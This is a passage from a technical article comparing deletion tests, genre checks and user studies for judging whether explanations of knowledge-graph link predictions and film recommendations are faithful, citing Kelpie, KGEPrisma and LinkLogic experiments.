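| YAGO3-10, TransE | 74% | 67% | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| YAGO3-10, ComplEx | 96% | 81% | 85.8% | 83.5% |
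| YAGO3-10, ConvE | 98% | 88% | 79.9% | 36.6% |

The two tests can give very different results for the same model. With TransE on YAGO3-10, removing the necessary explanations destroyed 74% of the predictions, but adding the sufficient explanations to other entities converted fewer than 5%. Kelpie was much better here at finding facts that a prediction depended on than facts that would produce the same prediction for another entity. It searches for the two sets separately, so they may contain different facts.

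Rossi and colleagues do not compare Kelpie with random removals, but they also tested Criage, which removes only one fact. Across five datasets, ComplEx lost only 3% to 18% of the predictions when retrained without the facts Criage chose, so retraining noise can't explain the losses of 59% to 98% with Kelpie. Part of Kelpie's lead over the other systems comes from removing more facts. Its necessary explanations contain 1.7 to 3.8 facts on average, and a version restricted to one fact did only about as well as the best competitor.

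### What changes when nothing is removed

In *From Latent to Lucid* (*Machine Learning*, 2026), Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues measured retraining noise directly. They introduced KGEPrisma, which finds the 40 training facts whose embeddings are closest to the predicted fact. It then looks for link patterns that are common around those facts but not around corrupted versions of them, and applies the most distinctive ones to the prediction.

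For each model and dataset, Wehner and colleagues chose 30 facts that the model ranked first, removed the explanations for all 30 from the training data, and retrained from scratch. As baselines, they also retrained after removing random paths near the predicted facts and after removing nothing. They averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows the share of predictions that still ranked first.

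| What they removed | FB15k-237, DistMult | WN18RR, TransE | Kinship, TransE | FB15k-237, TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Random nearby paths | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Kelpie's explanations | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| KGEPrisma's explanations (HSIC-Lasso version) | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.92 |

When DistMult was retrained on FB15k-237 without the facts in Kelpie's explanations, it lost 73% of the predictions. It lost 49% when random paths were removed instead, and 22% when nothing was removed. Only the 24-percentage-point difference between Kelpie's explanations and random paths reflects Kelpie's choice of facts. Predictions disappeared even with nothing removed partly because Wehner and colleagues picked facts that one trained model got exactly right, sometimes by luck, and a second training did not always repeat that luck. On Kinship, a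 graph of family relations in an Aboriginal Australian community, DistMult lost 45% of its predictions with no change to the data.

KGEPrisma has the best results in two of the four columns, but the comparison is fair only if the methods remove similar amounts of data. In one example, the model predicts that an actor's net worth is in US dollars. KGEPrisma's explanation lists three of the actor's films and the currency of their budgets, while AnyBURLExplainer, a competing method, gives only an award nomination shared with Bill Hader. Removing the longer explanation would probably damage the prediction more, even if its facts were no more relevant.

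When Wehner and colleagues call the explanation about Hader "not sensible", they are judging its plausibility. A link predictor might well use such a connection, since people nominated together often work in the same country.

The last column shows a limit of deletion tests. None of the methods did clearly better than random removal, because most of the chosen predictions linked an entity to itself, such as Kansas City to Kansas City. Wehner and colleagues conclude that TransE had memorised these links, so no other fact could explain them. The result also depends heavily on which predictions are chosen. With the same model and dataset, deleting the facts in Kelpie's explanations made the model lose 54% of the predictions in the experiment by Rossi and colleagues, and 10% here.

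Removing a real reason can also leave a prediction unchanged if another reason is enough to support it. After the best explanations for ConvE on Kinship were removed, half of the predictions still ranked first, and Wehner and colleagues could not tell why from the examples. Other family relations may have implied the same facts.

### Family relations as expected reasons

With family relations, researchers can also state good explanations before running an explanation method. *LinkLogic* (Kumar-Singh, Polleti and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark built from 6,260 parent-child links in Freebase, a general knowledge graph. If the model predicts that Leopold Mozart is a parent of Maria Mozart, a good explanation might be that her sibling Wolfgang is Leopold's child, or that her mother Anna was married to Leopold. The benchmark gives the sibling explanation a confidence of 1, because it defines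 siblings as people with the same two parents. It gives the marriage explanation 0.5, because a parent's spouse may be a step-parent.

The explanation method LinkLogic adds small random changes to the embeddings of the two entities in a predicted link 1,000 times. It then fits a regression to find the paths whose scores rise and fall with the prediction's score. Its top-ranked path agreed with the benchmark about 40% better than the top-ranked path from a baseline that used the model's plausibility scores to rank paths.

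This benchmark avoids some of the problems with genres. Family relations have definitions, and "sibling" is a far more specific reason than "also a drama". The labels still require some judgement. The single fact that Leopold is Wolfgang's parent also gets a confidence of 1, although by itself it implies nothing about Maria. The expected reasons are links in the same graph, many of which the model saw in training, so they are not held-out metadata.

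The benchmark also describes what should support a fact, which may differ from what the model uses. The most obvious evidence is the reverse link, that Maria is Leopold's child. When Kumar-Singh and colleagues allowed it as an explanation, LinkLogic ranked it first 95% of the time. They excluded it from the main comparison because it restates the prediction, but the model had usually trained on it. The explanations that scored well in that comparison may therefore have left out the evidence the model relied on most.

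Because the original data have no sibling relation, LinkLogic's explanations for ten predictions treated siblings as spouses, as in "Anne Frank, spouse, Margot Frank". Kumar-Singh and colleagues suggest that the model was substituting spouse, another symmetric relation, for sibling. After they added sibling links and retrained the model, it assigned six of the ten pairs to the right relation. The spouse explanation is false about the Frank family and scores nothing on the benchmark, but it may describe the model accurately.

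Kumar-Singh and colleagues measured fidelity separately, as the share of the variation in the model's scores that the regression could predict. It averaged only 0.29 for true facts. They did not remove the named links and retrain, but Wehner and colleagues did so on Kinship. They found that TransE relied most on inverse relations, which Kelpie's explanations consistently identified. After they removed the links in those explanations and retrained, only 1% of the predictions still ranked first. Finding an expected reason and showing that its removal changes the predictions is better evidence than either result alone.

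### Deletion scores and users' opinions

Yao and colleagues tested whether people prefer explanations that do well in a deletion test. Their score for an explanation E of a recommended film i is

CF(E) = max over j ≠ i of s′(j) − s′(i)

where s′ is the score after retraining without E. A positive value means that another film has taken first place. The score does not subtract the film's original lead, so it is hard to compare across recommendations. If removing E lowers a film's score by 0.05 and its rivals stay the same, CF is 0.03 for a film that had led by 0.02 but −0.15 for one that had led by 0.20. The removed films also become available for recommendation again, so one of them can take first place even if the score of film i has hardly changed.

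Yao and colleagues recruited 400 people and excluded 16 for poor-quality responses. Participants imagined they had watched nine popular films. They then saw a recommendation from a matrix factorization model, with three of the nine films given as the explanation. They rated 12 such explanations on seven questions. The table shows how the average ratings on four of those questions correlated with CF and with genre overlap, measured by the average Jaccard similarity that Kang and colleagues used.

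| Does the explanation... | Correlation with CF | Correlation with genre overlap |
|---|---|---|
| help you understand why we recommend this film? | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| convince you to watch it? | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| increase your trust in the system? | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| help you understand how the system works? | 0.37 | 0.46 |

CF had the higher correlation on six of the seven questions. Genre overlap was higher only on the question about understanding how the system works, which Yao and colleagues call transparency. One participant wrote, "The genres are matched. I can understand it." But the recommender received no genre information, and a match in genre does not show how the recommender works. These participants were describing a feeling of understanding, which an unfaithful explanation can also produce.

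The differences are too small to support a firm ranking. Each correlation is based on only 12 explanations, so it would have to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, and none does. Yao and colleagues also found that people gave significantly higher ratings to the explanation with a high CF than to the one with high genre overlap (4.12 against 3.76 out of 5 for understanding the recommendation). But this compares only two explanations, each with its own viewing history, and people may have found one of the recommendations easier to understand.

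Zanon and colleagues surveyed 103 papers and found only 14 with online user experiments, and two that used counterfactual metrics. They asked 55 people to compare two methods that explain recommendations by shared attributes. One favours common attributes, such as the genre drama, and the other favours rarer and more varied ones. More people chose the common attributes for trust and for understanding why the system had recommended a film, while the varied attributes did better at persuading people and telling them something new. The differences were not statistically significant, but they fit the comments in Yao and colleagues' study that a familiar category makes a recommendation seem easy to understand. Neither study shows that users can tell which explanation is faithful.

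### When the genre check and the deletion test disagree

An invented recommender shows how an explanation can pass one check and fail the other. Suppose the model has learned only about popularity and release year. A film's score is its popularity, from 0 to 1, plus 0.1 for every film in the user's history from the same year. The user has watched eight films:

- Alien, The Thing and Halloween, all horror films from 1978 to 1982
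- Titanic, Liar Liar and Men in Black, all from 1997
- Annie Hall (1977) and Tootsie (1982)

The model recommends Scream 2, a 1997 horror film with a popularity of 0.4 and a score of 0.7. Star Wars (1977) is second, with a popularity of 0.45 and a score of 0.55. An explanation method that ignores the model and looks for films with similar audiences picks the three older horror films.

| Films removed | Share that are horror | Fall in Scream 2's score | Scream 2 still ahead of Star Wars? |
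|---|---|---|---|
| Alien, The Thing, Halloween | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Titanic, Liar Liar, Men in Black | 0 | 0.30 | No |
| Three random films | 0.375 on average | 0.11 on average | In 43 of 56 cases |

The horror films pass the genre check. Of the 56 possible sets of three films, only this one matches so well, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. But removing them has no effect, so they do worse in the deletion test than random films. The three films from 1997 fail the genre check because they share no genre with Scream 2, but without them the model would recommend Star Wars.

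Rossi and colleagues found an implausible explanation that seems to be faithful. When a model correctly predicted where someone in YAGO3-10 was born, Kelpie's explanation was generally that the person played for a football team from that city. Playing for a team doesn't imply being born nearby, but they found that footballers in YAGO3-10 were born in their team's city unusually often, and that the dataset had little other personal information. Someone relying on common sense would have rejected the explanation and missed this bias in the data.

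*From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) proposes a way to make faithful explanations easier to understand. It starts with past interactions whose removal pushes the top recommendation out of the list, and a language model describes them using the items' metadata. For the three films from 1997, the description would be correct only if it named the release year. A language model given only their genres might make up a shared taste, and the deletion test on the films would not detect the mistake.

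The table sets out what each combination of results would justify saying, assuming a fair comparison with random films in both checks.

| Genre check | Deletion test | What one can say |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The recommendation depended on these films, and they resemble it in a way people recognise. The shared genre may still not be why they mattered. |
| Pass | Fail | The films resemble the recommendation, but there is no evidence that it depended on them. |
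| Fail | Pass | The recommendation depended on these films, probably for a reason that the genre labels don't capture. |
| Fail | Fail | Neither check supports the explanation. |

A failed deletion test is weaker evidence when the user's history is repetitive. If someone has watched 30 Disney cartoons, removing five of them may not affect a recommendation of Dumbo, even though the cartoons are the reason for it. Kelpie's test for sufficient explanations can help here, by adding the five cartoons to the histories of people who have watched none and checking whether the model then recommends Dumbo to them. In the invented example, adding the three older horror films to another user's history would not change the score of Scream 2, while adding the three films from 1997 would raise it by 0.3.
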